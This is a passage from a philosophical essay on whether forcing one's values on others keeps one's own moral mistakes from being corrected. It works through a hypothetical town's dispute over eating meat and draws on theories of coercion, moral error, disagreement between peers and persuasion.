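# Persuasion, coercion and moral error: whether forcing one's values on others prevents the correction of one's own mistakes

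## The argument and the terms it uses

People who are sure that some practice is wrong can try to convince those who engage in it, or they can make them stop. Philosophers have offered several reasons for preferring to convince. One of these concerns the people who would do the compelling: they may be mistaken themselves, and compulsion cuts them off from the replies and the evidence that would show it. John Stuart Mill and Karl Popper both defended versions of this argument, which starts from fallibilism, the view that any of one's beliefs, however well supported, may be mistaken. It has five steps:

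1. Anyone may be wrong about a value.
2. People can discover such a mistake only through reasons or experience that reach them from others.
3. Persuasion keeps those routes open.
4. Compulsion closes them.
5. So compulsion makes the mistakes of those who compel last longer, besides imposing those mistakes on everyone else.

A moral error here means holding a moral view that one would have sufficient reason to give up. Theories of ethics differ on what makes such a view an error. Correction means giving up or revising a moral view because of a reason or experience that counts against it. The enforcer is the person, group or state that makes others act on its values.

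Step 2 is too strong, because people do catch their own mistakes. Someone may notice that two of her convictions clash, or find after living by a principle for ten years that she cannot stand the result. The argument still works if "only" is changed to "often", but it then supports the weaker conclusion that compulsion would slow correction down without ruling it out.

Step 4 is harder to defend. A law can punish an act while leaving everyone free to denounce the law, so compulsion does not obviously prevent anything except the act itself. How much it prevents depends on the kind of compulsion.

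### One town and five policies

In a hypothetical town, a large majority is sure that eating meat is wrong, but a minority disagrees and keeps buying lamb. The majority sees itself as protecting animals, not as saving meat-eaters from their own bad habits. It has five ways to act on its conviction that eating meat is wrong.

| Term | Meaning | What the town does |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Trying to change someone's mind by giving reasons they can examine and answer | Argues with meat-eaters |
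| Propaganda | Trying to change minds with no readiness to be answered or to change one's own | Runs one-sided advertising |
| Coercion | Getting someone to act against their own judgement by force or by the threat of a penalty | Fines meat-eaters |
| Technical control | Designing devices, software or surroundings so that nobody can do the forbidden act | Programs shop tills to refuse the sale |
| Direct manipulation of motives | Changing what someone wants or intends by a route that bypasses their reasoning, such as a drug or an implant | Gives everyone a drug that removes the appetite for meat |

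When the town argues, the minority can do everything the majority can. A farmer can dispute the figures on animal suffering, a customer can ask why leather shoes are all right, and someone who gave up meat and fell ill can say so. Any of them might win. In *Persuasion as a Political Concept*, the political scientists Burnell and Reeve (1984) treat the possibility of losing the argument as part of persuasion. On their account, persuaders offer reasons in good faith, and those reasons work through the listener's own reasoning. Persuaders must regard the reasons as good ones for someone in the listener's position, be prepared in principle to respond to doubts and share their own, and accept that their own position could change, however unlikely they think this is.

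This comes close to making step 3 true by definition. Persuasion keeps the routes open because people who argue with closed minds do not count as persuading. How often people who think they are persuading meet this standard is still an open question. Even when they do not, a reply to a public argument may change the mind of someone in the audience, if not the speaker's.

The line between persuasion and threats is also disputed. Burnell and Reeve draw it according to who controls the consequences. A friend who warns a smoker about disease is reporting a risk, but one who says he will end the friendship unless the smoker quits is bargaining rather than persuading. Their political case is harder to classify. A minister tells workers in a nationalised industry that a pay rise will lead to job losses and calls this a prediction, but the jobs will go only if the government declines to raise its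 subsidy. A council that tells the butcher his shop has no future is in the same position if it also sets his rent.

The minority can answer advertising if it can pay for posters of its own, but nobody at the council is listening for a reply. A campaign can be at fault without saying anything false. Burnell and Reeve imagine a man who gets a friend to give up smoking by reporting a doctor's lecture. He has still persuaded his friend if he misremembers the figures and exaggerates them by accident, but he has manipulated him if he inflates them on purpose, even out of real concern. By the same test, a council that honestly gets its figures wrong can still be persuading, provided it will hear the farmer who points out the mistake. A council that prints only accurate figures but refuses to hear the farmer is making propaganda, as the table defines it. Burnell and Reeve have a similar worry that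 indoctrination places people "beyond the reach of persuasion", though they concede that they have not defined its boundaries precisely.

Some philosophers would count lies in the advertisements as coercion, on the ground that a lie takes power away from the person who believes it. Mahon (2024), in *Why deception is worse than coercion*, rejects this view. He argues that force makes people contribute to an end, while lies trick them into contributing, and he thinks lying is worse. The distinction matters for correction because a customer who pays a fine knows that somebody has overruled him, while one who believes a false poster does not know there is anything to object to.

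#### The fine

Philosophers have argued over coercion more than over any of the other terms. In *Coercion*, an entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kiener defines it as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions. He divides it into physical coercion, which determines what a body does, and volitional coercion, which usually works through threats. Most of the modern debate goes back to a 1969 article by Robert Nozick, who dealt only with threats. In the simplified version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his analysis has six conditions, and the fine can meet them all. The town (1) aims to keep a customer from buying lamb and (2) communicates with him, (3) telling him that if he buys, it will do something that makes buying less attractive to him than not buying. He (4) finds this credible and (5) does not buy, (6) partly to make the penalty less likely.

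If coercion requires that the customer does not buy, then one who buys the lamb anyway and pays the penalty has been threatened but not coerced. Most theorists accept this, but others, including Grant Lamond, look at what the coercer does and count the attempt as coercion too. Their view is more useful for the argument from correction, because we need to judge the policy and because the defiant customer matters to the argument. He still eats meat where the majority can see how he gets on.

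A second dispute is over what separates a threat from an offer. The usual answer is that a threat leaves people worse off than some baseline, so whether a proposal is a threat depends on the baseline chosen. In Nozick's example, a slave owner who beats his slave every day proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does some task. The proposal is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which makes it a threat. The town council could exploit the same ambiguity by raising everyone's local tax by two hundred pounds and returning the money to households that buy no meat. The scheme is a penalty for meat-eaters if the baseline is last year's tax, and a reward for the other households if it is this year's.

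Philosophers also disagree about whether "coercion" implies wrongdoing. On what Kiener calls moralised views, only illegitimate proposals coerce, so an employer who tells staff to do their jobs or lose them is not coercing them. Non-moralised views allow that coercion can be right, as when a police officer shouts "drop the gun or I will shoot" at a gunman. The argument from correction needs the non-moralised sense, because otherwise a majority certain that its fine is just would conclude that it was coercing no one and that the argument did not apply to it.

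Under the fine, the minority can still speak, publish, vote and campaign for repeal, and its members can still eat meat if they pay. But they have lost a form of leverage, because the majority now gets its way whether or not it convinces them. It therefore no longer has to listen to them, although it still can.

#### The till

A till that blocks the sale removes the option of eating meat and paying for it. It does not coerce the customer on Nozick's conditions, because he faces no threat. Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, objects to treating coercion as pressure on someone's will. He looks instead at the power to enforce decisions about what others will do, and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him, at the use of force and threats to "constrain, disable, harm or undermine" a person's ability to act. A till uses no violence, so it does not fit his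 account perfectly either. But somebody had to make the butcher install it, and if he did so because the town threatened to close his shop, the town coerced him in the way Nozick describes.

So technical control should have its own name, whichever theory of coercion is right. Members of the minority can still complain, drive to the next town, or buy from a farmer for cash, but they cannot break the rule at the counter and let others judge the result.

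The border is again a matter of degree. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses "sludge" to mean deliberate obstacles that discourage people from choosing something. A till that demanded six confirmations before selling a sausage would be an example. A "nudge" is gentler, as when a cafeteria manager puts the healthier food at eye level. Philosophers have not agreed on when a nudge becomes manipulation. Unlike a till that refuses the sale, neither sludge nor a nudge removes the option.

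#### The drug

The drug leaves members of the minority free to speak and to shop. They could still argue that the town had no right to drug them, or that the butcher has lost his living, but they are much less likely to argue for eating meat because they no longer want any.

Philosophers who write about free will discuss "global" manipulation, which reprograms a person's whole mind, for example by direct neurological engineering. Ordinary manipulation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, includes guilt trips and nagging. The town's drug falls between the two, since it uses an extraordinary method to change a single appetite. It also doesn't fit the popular theory that manipulation is hidden influence. The council could announce the dose on the front page of the local paper, and the drug would still give nobody a reason to stop eating meat. As the term is used here, manipulation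 depends on whether the influence works by giving reasons, not on whether it is secret. A resident whom the majority has convinced, and who asks for the drug because lamb still tempts him, is a different case, because he had reasons before he took the drug and can tell the others what they were.

### Respect and peace

Two better-known arguments also count against forcing values on people. Both would hold even if the enforcer were right about everything.

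One of them appeals to respect. In *The Right to Lie*, the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard (1986) asks whether people could possibly assent to the way they are treated. To assent, they need to know what is going on and have some power over it. Lies remove the knowledge and force removes the power, so she calls coercion and deception "the roots of all evil". One may argue with people who seem to be doing wrong, but may not trick or force them, even if one is right. In a companion piece, *What's Wrong With Lying?*, Korsgaard imagines someone who steals a voter's registration card and casts her vote for the candidate she would have chosen. The thief has still wronged the voter, because the decision was hers to make.

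Korsgaard also distinguishes two ways to defend juries. One is to claim that twelve people pool their wisdom and so reach better verdicts, which is a factual claim and may be false. The other is to say that the community has a right to judge those who offend against it, however well or badly it judges. The argument from correction is of the first kind, because it depends on how people actually come to notice their mistakes, and it might fail in a particular town. Korsgaard's own case against force is of the second kind.

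The two do overlap. Korsgaard points out that Kant thought respect requires us to suppose that another person's mistaken judgement contains some truth, and to look for it. Anyone who does that will sometimes learn something, but on Kant's view we owe people this attitude even when they have nothing to teach us.

Respect alone may not settle the case of the town either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, Kant allowed the state to coerce people who violate the rights of others, because such coercion hinders a hindrance to freedom. If animals had such rights, the fine might be permissible, but the majority might be wrong about whether they do.

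The argument from peace is more practical. One congregation might believe that God forbids meat, and another of about equal strength that the gods demand animal sacrifice, with each expecting disobedience to bring ruin on everybody. If sincere conviction justifies force, it justifies force on both sides, and they will fight until they are exhausted or one of them wins after heavy losses. Each can see that toleration would do less harm without doubting its own creed.

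This reasoning is strongest between equals. A majority of nine to one has less to fear from a fight, and a town that uses the drug may never face one. The argument from correction does not weaken in the same way. If the majority is wrong about meat, it will have fewer occasions to find out once the drug has ended the town's quarrels.

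## What it means to be wrong about a value

Step 1 of the argument is that anyone may be wrong about a value. Most people would agree, but philosophers dispute what being wrong about a value means. A resident who believes the town has twelve butchers is wrong if it has eleven, and anyone can check by counting them. If she believes that eating meat is wrong, counting can't show whether she is mistaken, and theories of ethics differ on what would make her so. On some theories, she could be mistaken in a way that no argument or experience would ever reveal, so keeping discussion open would not help her.

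Moral realists have the simplest account. They think there are moral facts that do not depend on what anyone believes. As Gamester (2021) explains in *Fallibility without Facts*, a judgement is then correct if it represents the world as it is. The whole town could therefore be wrong about meat, even after centuries of careful thought. This is enough to support step 1, but it may undermine step 2, the claim that people often learn of their mistakes from others, because facts that do not depend on belief might also be impossible to discover. Realists therefore have to add that discussion tends to bring people closer to the moral facts, and critics doubt that realists can explain how. Lenman (2014), in *Gibbardian Humility*, complains that they credit people with "a grotesquely underdescribed species of extra-sensory perception".

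Other philosophers identify the right values with those a person would endorse after ideal reflection, once she knew all the relevant facts and had thought everything through. She is in error if what she thinks now differs from what she would think then. A thought experiment in Bex-Priestley's *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism* (2018) helps show where such reflection might lead, though he uses it to discuss a different theory. He imagines a hall of hypothetical observers, arranged by how well informed and how sensitive they are. Someone picks the observer he most admires, Irene. But Irene may think she could do better and admire Jon, who in turn admires Karen. The chain may stop at an observer who sees nothing left to improve, go on for ever, or loop back to Irene. An endless chain can still settle a question if every observer from some point on gives the same answer.

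On this account, reflection could in principle correct every error, and other people's replies are an obvious source of the information it needs. But two people's chains of reflection may not end in the same place. The majority and the minority might both reflect perfectly and still disagree about lamb, without either being mistaken.

### Egan's objection to Blackburn

Expressivists think moral claims express attitudes rather than describe facts. On their view, someone who says eating meat is wrong is expressing disapproval of it. This makes it hard to explain how someone could be mistaken about a value. A man who wants the cat to be on the mat when it is somewhere else has not made a mistake, and disapproval seems more like wanting than believing.

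Although Simon Blackburn is an expressivist, he wants to keep ordinary moral talk, including talk of being wrong, a project he calls quasi-realism. He explains self-doubt in terms of qualities he admires, such as information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination and coherence. He sees that other people hold bad opinions because they lack these qualities, and he thinks it would be "unpardonably smug" to exempt himself. On this account, people who worry that their view of meat is mistaken are worrying that they would abandon it if they were better informed, more imaginative and so on. This fits the argument from correction well, because a farmer who disputes the figures on animal suffering may be supplying information they lack.

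Egan objects in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* (2007) that the account fails for one kind of error. He calls a belief stable if no change that the believer would endorse as an improvement would lead her to abandon it. A fundamental error is a belief that is both stable and mistaken. Other people can clearly make such errors. The standard example is a perfectly coherent Caligula who thinks that torturing people is the thing to do, and who would still think so after any change he would count as an improvement. But on Blackburn's account, one of his own beliefs can be mistaken only if some improvement would lead him to give it up, which means that the belief is not stable. So he knows in advance that he is free of a kind of error to which everyone else is liable, which is the smugness he wanted to avoid.

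Blackburn replied in 2009 that Egan had confused two claims. Blackburn accepts that a belief is true if no actual improvement would undermine it. He rejects the claim that it is true if nothing he would *recognise* as an improvement would undermine it, because he, like Caligula, might fail to recognise an improvement.

The distinction is a good one, but most of those who have written about the exchange think it leaves something out. Ridge, in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken* (2015), agrees that Egan slips between the two claims, but points out that Blackburn never says precisely what state of mind someone is in when she thinks that a stable belief of hers might be false. Beddor, in *Fallibility for Expressivists* (2020), finds Blackburn's reply circular. Blackburn says that replacing a false belief with the truth would be an improvement. That guarantees that a belief which survives every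 improvement is true, but only because it explains improvement in terms of error, when he set out to explain error in terms of improvement.

Ridge answers that a person can expect a belief to survive every improvement while allowing that it might not, much as she expects the sun to rise tomorrow without ruling out a catastrophe. Egan's conclusion then applies only to someone who is *certain* that her belief would survive, and such a person is already smug. Beddor instead drops the link with improvement. In his example, a student named Ava has written a term paper arguing that eating meat is wrong, but admits that she might be mistaken. On his analysis, she is expressing less than full confidence in her view. She can also doubt whether her view would be right even if it survived ideal reflection, a doubt that Blackburn's account could not allow for.

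Expressivists who take this route treat moral beliefs as attitudes, so they have to explain what partial confidence is. Partial confidence can't be weak disapproval, because Ava might be almost sure that eating meat is slightly wrong, or only half sure that it is very wrong. Beddor builds on a suggestion that separates how severely someone would blame meat-eaters from how firmly she is committed to blaming them.

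Bex-Priestley thinks that part of Egan's objection still holds. He argues that an expressivist cannot consistently believe that one of her own judgements is both stable and false, and he is happy to accept this. She can doubt any of her moral judgements, including the ones she holds most dear, but she has to think that she could correct her mistakes.

If Blackburn, Ridge or Beddor is right, a town of expressivists can doubt itself as thoroughly as anyone. Egan's view, if right, would still be a poor excuse for a ban, although the majority might use it to argue that the minority may be beyond the reach of reasons while the majority knows that it is not. The majority is immune only from errors that no improvement it would accept could correct, and arguing with the minority could not correct those anyway. It can still make errors that a farmer's reply might expose. Egan's conclusion even gives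 it an extra reason to listen, since if it is wrong about meat, some improvement must exist that would show it. The greater risk is that the majority will take its neighbours for Caligulas. Bex-Priestley says that he has not met a single person he believes to be in that hopeless position, and that he would have to inspect each new person to find out.

### Relativism and tolerance

Relativists think moral claims are true or false only relative to something, usually a society's moral code. If the code is whatever most people in the society accept, the majority cannot be wrong about meat, and step 1 is false of the people it was meant to restrain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* describes a more careful version, in which the truth of a moral claim depends on what the code's fundamental standards actually warrant. People can misread their own standards. Before the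 American Civil War, opponents of slavery could argue from values their fellow citizens already held. Similarly, the town's deepest standard might be to avoid needless suffering, and a farmer might show that grazing sheep causes less of it than growing the crops that would replace them.

The careful version of relativism seems to make a dissident automatically wrong if she rejects her society's fundamental standards. A relativist also has to specify which society counts, since a butcher belongs to a town, a church and a country, which may have different views about lamb. So a relativist can explain how people come to apply their code better, but finds it harder to explain how they could discover that the code was bad.

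Many people nevertheless regard relativism as the natural ground for leaving others alone. Williams, in *Interlude*, a chapter of his 1972 introduction to ethics, calls this "possibly the most absurd view to have been advanced even in moral philosophy". What he calls the vulgar version consists of three claims:

1. "Right" can only mean "right for a given society".
2. "Right for a given society" means, roughly, that the practice helps to keep that society going.
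3. Therefore it is wrong for people in one society to condemn or interfere with the values of another.

The word "wrong" in claim 3 has a sense that claim 1 rules out. A consistent relativist could say only that staying out is right for *our* society, and this may well be untrue. If a society's code requires it to convert its neighbours by force, then doing so is right by that code.

Williams argues that the nature of morality does not imply a general duty not to interfere. He does not deny that people have often interfered where they should not have, sometimes more brutally than the people they were trying to stop. But a burglar who finds the owner of the house trying to murder somebody is not obliged to let the murder happen just because he is trespassing.

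The philosopher David Wong tried to reconnect relativism with tolerance by adding the principle that we should not interfere with people unless we could justify the interference to them if they were rational and well informed. If relativism is true, such a justification will often be impossible, because the two sides start from different values. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the added principle is already a principle of tolerance. Relativism makes the principle apply to more cases, but doesn't give anyone who rejects it a reason to accept it.

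The argument from correction therefore should not rely on relativism, and it does not need moral realism either. In *Utopia and Violence*, Popper thought that there is no scientific way of choosing between two ends. Some people love violence and would find a peaceful life trivial, and no experiment will prove them wrong. Yet he thought that ends can be rationally criticised, and that argument could be very helpful in deciding on them. For example, he argues in the essay against a certain kind of political ideal by showing that pursuing it is likely to produce violence, and admits that this will appeal only to people who hate violence. Such an argument connects the disputed end with something else the listener cares about.

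In *How are moral assertions connected with the world of facts?*, the physicist David Deutsch (2002) suggests a further way in which facts bear on values. He accepts that nobody can deduce a moral claim from a factual one, but he thinks that wrong values generally go with false factual theories, and he points to the conspiracy theories that flourish among supporters of bad causes. If he is right, one way to test a moral view is to check the factual beliefs its defenders rely on. This is probably good advice, but a handful of examples does not establish a general principle, and someone with wrong values may still have the relevant facts right, as a torturer may understand pain very well.

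### Disagreement between careful people

People can easily admit that they could be wrong without changing anything. Disagreement gives them a more specific reason for doubt. In David Christensen's example, two friends divide a restaurant bill in their heads. One is confident that each person owes $43, and the other is equally confident that it is $45. If they are about equally good at arithmetic, Christensen thinks, each should become much less sure. Adam Elga has defended the general rule that one should give a peer's opinion the same weight as one's own, where a peer is someone just as likely to be right.

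Suppose a resident has reflected on her values more carefully than 99.9 per cent of humanity. In a world of eight billion people, about eight million have still reflected at least as carefully, and many of them disagree with her. It would be surprising if she were right on every point where they disagree.

The figure of eight million is weaker evidence than it looks. Some of those people agree with her, and many of the rest grew up with the same religion or read the same books, so they did not all reach their views independently. Long reflection does not make someone reliable either. The friends in the restaurant can judge each other by earlier bills that somebody checked, but moral thinkers have no such record. Elga himself thought that his rule has less force in disputes like the one over abortion. People who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related questions too, so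 each has reason to think the other is not a peer. The town could say the same about its meat-eaters, but then the further someone's views were from the majority's, the less the majority would have to worry about them.

Philosophers who defend a steadfast reply, such as Thomas Kelly, think that whether to hold firm depends on how good one's reasons actually are. If one friend has added correctly, she need not give ground because the other made a mistake. Moral examples can make this view attractive. Lenman says that he does not often wonder whether wanton cruelty might be all right, and he does not think he is at fault for this. But people who have reasoned badly usually feel just as steadfast as people who have reasoned well, and Lenman also remarks that history is full of people who were equally confident of moral beliefs he rejects.

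The case against compulsion should not rest on loss of confidence alone. A majority whose confidence fell from 95 to 70 per cent might still think the fine worthwhile, because if it is right, animals suffer for every year it hesitates. The argument from correction requires only that there is a real chance of error and that compulsion makes the error harder to find. A steadfast person can accept both claims. She can also accept Lenman's rule for moral conversation, that we should not demand that others be more open to changing their minds than we are.

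### Whether argument would bring people together

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a paper about the long-term future, consider it unlikely that people would eventually agree even if everybody went on listening and reflecting. The agreement they have in mind is demanding, because most people with power would have to arrive at an accurate view of what is good and be motivated to act on it.

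People today agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy. But these are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement may be shallow. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters and someone who thinks that only satisfied preferences matter both want to cure diseases. If technology let each pursue their ideal directly, the first might aim at undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences left, which the second would regard as a disaster. Some present agreement also owes more to pressure than to argument. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president reported a divine revelation after years of pressure from the federal government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. People have also not reflected on their values for very long, so their views may still diverge, just as two walkers who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions are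 close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

MacAskill and Moorhouse take little reassurance from past moral progress, since much of it came from mistreated groups speaking up, organising and going on strike. Chickens, of which humans slaughter some 200 million a day, can do none of these things. This is a problem for the argument from correction, because the town's majority may be right that the victims of its neighbours' error cannot take part in the discussion.

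Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of the paper, argues more generally that if moral realism is true, the correct ethics will probably seem alien, and people may resist learning it or feel little motivation to follow it. If realism is false, there is little reason to expect people who start from different intuitions and reflect in different ways to reach the same conclusions. MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in compromise. For example, environmentalists might keep the Earth as it is while utilitarians spread happiness to distant galaxies.

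Lenman is more optimistic about people who actually have to live together. He conjectures that their disagreements are seldom fundamental in Egan's sense, because even people in deep disputes agree about a great many things, and none of them is fully informed or fully rational. He may well be right about such people, and MacAskill and Moorhouse may well be right about a distant future in which people can redesign their own minds. The town's quarrel over meat is the kind Lenman has in mind, but he doesn't guarantee that it would end.

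Correction does not require agreement, because two sides can both give up views for good reasons while moving further apart. After ten years of argument, the majority might realise that its case against meat also applies to milk and eggs, while the minority might realise that its case for eating lamb also applies to hunting, which it had always opposed. Each side would have corrected an inconsistency, but they would disagree about more than before. Not every change of mind is a correction, though. If reflection is partly a random walk, as MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest, people may also drift from one view to another without learning anything. A realist would point out that at least one side in the town may have reasoned its way further from the truth.

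## How arguing exposes the arguer to correction

Step 3 of the argument is that persuasion preserves the ways people learn of their moral mistakes. It plainly does this for listeners, who may hear reasons they had not thought of. The case against compulsion depends on the less obvious claim that persuasion also does this for the person trying to persuade.

### An exchange about lamb

Suppose a teacher who belongs to the town's majority tells a sheep farmer that eating lamb is wrong. He can't do much except disagree. But when he asks why, she says that it causes suffering and that nobody needs to do it. If this is a good reason, it counts equally against anything else that causes needless suffering, but not against meat that causes none. It also depends on facts about how lambs live and die and what people need to eat.

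The farmer now has several ways to reply. He can dispute the facts by pointing out that his lambs spend their lives on a hillside with their mothers and that the abattoir is four miles away. He can bring his sister, who gave up meat for two years and became anaemic although she followed her doctor's advice. Or he can look for a counterexample, a case in which the teacher's reason leads to an answer she doesn't accept. His neighbour, for instance, eats deer that cars have killed on the main road. This causes no extra suffering, yet the teacher thinks it is wrong too.

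She now holds three beliefs that cannot all be true:

1. Eating meat is always wrong.
2. Eating meat is wrong only when it causes needless suffering.
3. Eating the deer causes no suffering.

She could give up the first claim and accept that the neighbour does nothing wrong, which would be a small correction. She could give up the second and say that eating an animal's body is disrespectful however the animal died. This keeps her conclusion, but the new reason has other implications, and the farmer can ask whether it is also disrespectful to play a violin strung with sheep gut. She could attack the third, perhaps with the weak argument that a taste for venison makes drivers careless, or she could change the subject.

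To be consistent, she must give up at least one of these beliefs, but logic doesn't determine which. If eating any animal is disrespectful, she moves away from the truth by making an exception for the deer. A counterexample exposes an inconsistency, but someone may resolve it by giving up a true belief. The sister's illness doesn't contradict anything the teacher believes about suffering, but it is still useful because it may lead her to allow exceptions for people who cannot stay healthy without meat.

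This happens in real disputes. Rini (2018), in *Abortion, Ultrasound, and Moral Persuasion*, cites an example from the ethicist Paul Lauritzen. Some opponents of abortion argue that a late-stage fetus is a person by pointing to the bodily features visible in an ultrasound image. They think an early embryo is a person too, but it has none of those features, so they need either a different reason or a different view of embryos. Others can point out this problem only because these opponents gave a reason.

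### Popper and Habermas on what arguers owe

The teacher's reason has these implications whether or not she wants to hear them. How she responds when the farmer points them out depends on her attitude, and Popper thought this attitude separates argument from propaganda. In "Utopia and Violence", a chapter of *Conjectures and Refutations*, he notes that propagandists often use arguments too, and that reasonable people may believe their own arguments are conclusive. But reasonable people are also ready "possibly to be convinced" by the other side. He sums up their attitude in an imaginary remark that begins "I think I am right, but I may be wrong". The speaker then proposes a discussion, since both sides are more likely to get near the truth that way than by each insisting they are right.

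Popper's test is hard to pass. If the teacher brings the farmer a cake and a leaflet and listens politely to everything he says, but never considers that he might be right, she is as much a propagandist as whoever writes the council's posters. Popper thought that even gentle, one-sided persuasion was likely to lead to violence, and he recalled the people who waged wars for a religion of love and burned others alive out of a sincere wish to save their souls. These examples show that kind motives do not prevent violence, but not that certainty usually produces it, since many missionaries have been certain all their lives without hurting anybody. The argument from correction depends only on the weaker claim that the teacher is unlikely to learn much from her visit.

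Popper borrows two rules from the courts: hear both sides, and let no one judge her own case. The teacher can follow the first rule by listening, but she can't follow the second alone, because she would be deciding whether the deer has refuted her. An onlooker may be a better judge, which is one reason to argue in public.

He also advises reformers to argue about concrete evils rather than ideal societies. People who suffer from poverty or unemployment can describe it to those who don't, but people know an ideal society only from their dreams. The farmer can tell the teacher what losing his flock would mean, though the lambs, who face the most concrete evil, can't describe it. Neither the farmer nor the teacher can report from a world in which nobody eats meat.

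If the majority saves time by listening only to its more sensible critics, it risks missing an important objection. Another of Popper's arguments, set out in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, suggests why. He argued, against thinkers who claimed to foresee the course of history, that nobody can predict what people will know in the future, because anyone who could would know it already. By the same reasoning, the majority can't tell beforehand which critic has the objection that matters.

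Popper called his own commitment to argument an "irrational faith in the attitude of reasonableness", and he made an exception for defence against people who would rather shoot than listen.

Burnell and Reeve included a similar readiness in their definition of persuasion, but other definitions leave it out. McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, discusses one on which a speaker persuades a listener if she sets out to change his mind by giving him reasons and succeeds because of those reasons. A gifted speaker could persuade thousands of people in this sense without ever reconsidering her own view, so step 3 may be false of her.

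The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas tried to derive a similar standard from speech itself, so that it would not depend on anyone's faith. In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), he distinguishes two ways of using language. In strategic action, a speaker tries to get a result out of the listener by whatever works. In communicative action, both try to reach an understanding and then act on it, and a speaker makes three claims at once. When the teacher tells the butcher that he ought to stop selling lamb, she claims that the facts are as she takes them to be, that the norm she appeals to is right, and that she means what she says. The butcher can challenge any of the three. By speaking, she has in effect guaranteed that she could support the first two with reasons. She can support the third only by behaving consistently, so the butcher has reason to doubt her sincerity if he has seen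 her eating lamb.

On this view, the teacher took on a duty to answer as soon as she made an assertion, whatever her attitude. If she asserts that lamb is wrong and then refuses to say why, her refusal conflicts with the act of asserting it. Habermas also thought that arguing seriously presupposes certain rules: anyone able to contribute may take part, anyone may question any claim, and only the better argument should decide the matter. In his later work on ethics he added that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept the consequences of everyone's following it. The majority therefore can't settle the question of lamb at a meeting without inviting the farmers.

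Relying on a duty to give reasons has two problems. First, the duty is weaker than a readiness to change one's mind. A practised politician can answer every question for an hour without changing hers. Second, people often speak strategically while appearing not to. Habermas replied that strategic speech depends on the ordinary kind, much as a lie works only because people mostly expect the truth. He may be right, but it does not follow that any particular speaker has accepted the duty. Habermas can explain why the farmer is entitled to an answer, but whether the teacher thinks before she gives it still depends on something like Popper's attitude.

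### Rini on being open to persuasion

Regina Rini asks what people owe to those who try to change their moral views. In her main example, Alana and Bradley have had poor service in a restaurant, and Bradley does not want to leave a tip. Alana gives him reasons to leave one, for example that waiters earn very little and the mistakes may have been the chef's. Bradley can ignore her, tell her to mind her own business, put down some cash to keep her happy, argue back, or agree. Rini counts him as open to persuasion whether he argues back or agrees, because either way he has engaged with her reasons. If he leaves cash to keep her happy, he has done what she wanted but may not have engaged with them.

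Rini thinks people have a moral obligation to be open in this way. By offering reasons, Alana treats Bradley as someone who can weigh them, and if he refuses to consider them, he denies her the same respect. Rini mentions that closed-minded people may also end up knowing less, but she sets this aside, so her case would hold even if nobody learned anything from moral arguments. Her case also doesn't depend on doubt, since someone who is entirely confident can still owe others a hearing and need not be less confident afterwards.

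Like the duty to give to charity, the obligation lets people use their judgement about when to act on it. Otherwise they would spend all their time listening to strangers' opinions of how they raise their children. Rini also thinks that people owe very little to a fanatic, who offers reasons but will not consider any in return, or to a speaker who may not be sincere. But a fanatic may have noticed something that everyone else has missed, so the teacher might have good reason to listen to him to correct her own mistakes, even if respect does not require it.

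Rini then applies her view to the case of abortion. She argues that a woman seeking an abortion sometimes ought to look at ultrasound images of the fetus with an open mind, although Rini believes that abortion is permissible and finds this conclusion "repellent". The woman owes this to other people, not to the fetus, and only if some of them sincerely think that the images give her a reason to decide differently. She owes nothing to protesters who try to intimidate her or to clinics that deceive her. Opponents of abortion have the same obligation to listen to women who seek one. Rini's model is Lisa, a 23-year-old who asked to see the picture and then went ahead with the abortion.

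One objection is that this asks too much of women at a difficult time. Rini accepts that it sometimes does, for example when a woman's whole community is hostile, but she thinks that exempting all women would treat them as less than full moral agents. She also cites a study in which just over a fifth of the women who looked at the images reported guilt, depression or sadness, while more than a third said that they felt "fine", "okay" or nothing. Still, the mutual obligation is harder on these women than on campaigners, who can fulfil their side of it in comfort.

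Rini rejects laws that force women seeking abortions to look at ultrasound images. In late 2017, Louisiana, Texas and Wisconsin required clinics to give every woman seeking an abortion an ultrasound and show her the images. A legislature that requires a scan still can't make a woman think about what she sees. Oklahoma's law, which a court struck down, expressly allowed women to avert their eyes. Legislators who rely on such a law also learn nothing from a woman who looks away.

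McKenna argues that images can give people reasons, though a critic might say that they only work on people's feelings. McKenna's example is a video that shows the horrors of factory farming with hardly any narration. Viewers who come to oppose factory farming because of what they see are responding to reasons, even though nobody has stated any. *Ultrasound Viewers' Attribution of Moral Status to Fetal Humans* defends a similar conclusion about the small proportion of viewers whose moral judgement shifts when they see a fetus. In *Normative ethics, conversion, and pictures as tools of moral persuasion*, McGrath gives a qualified defence of activists who use pictures. As Rini quotes her, someone who dislikes a picture only because it might win converts for the other side has no principled objection to it.

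The majority could therefore film the abattoir and still be persuading, as long as the farmer can answer with a film of the hillside and somebody watches it. McKenna points out that plain facts can be just as one-sided as pictures, because a speaker can pick only the ones that suit her.

### Whether argument favours the side that is right

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, makes the bolder claim in Slate Star Codex's *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017) that argument, in good conditions, favors the side that is right. He calls it an asymmetric weapon because that side will have better evidence and more compelling principles. A symmetric weapon works equally well for people who are right and people who are wrong. Violence is symmetric because bad people can punch as hard as good people. Moving documentaries are also symmetric, since a health agency can film a smoker who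 got lung cancer and a tobacco company can film a man who got cancer from asbestos. If people who are right win using only symmetric weapons, they win "by coincidence".

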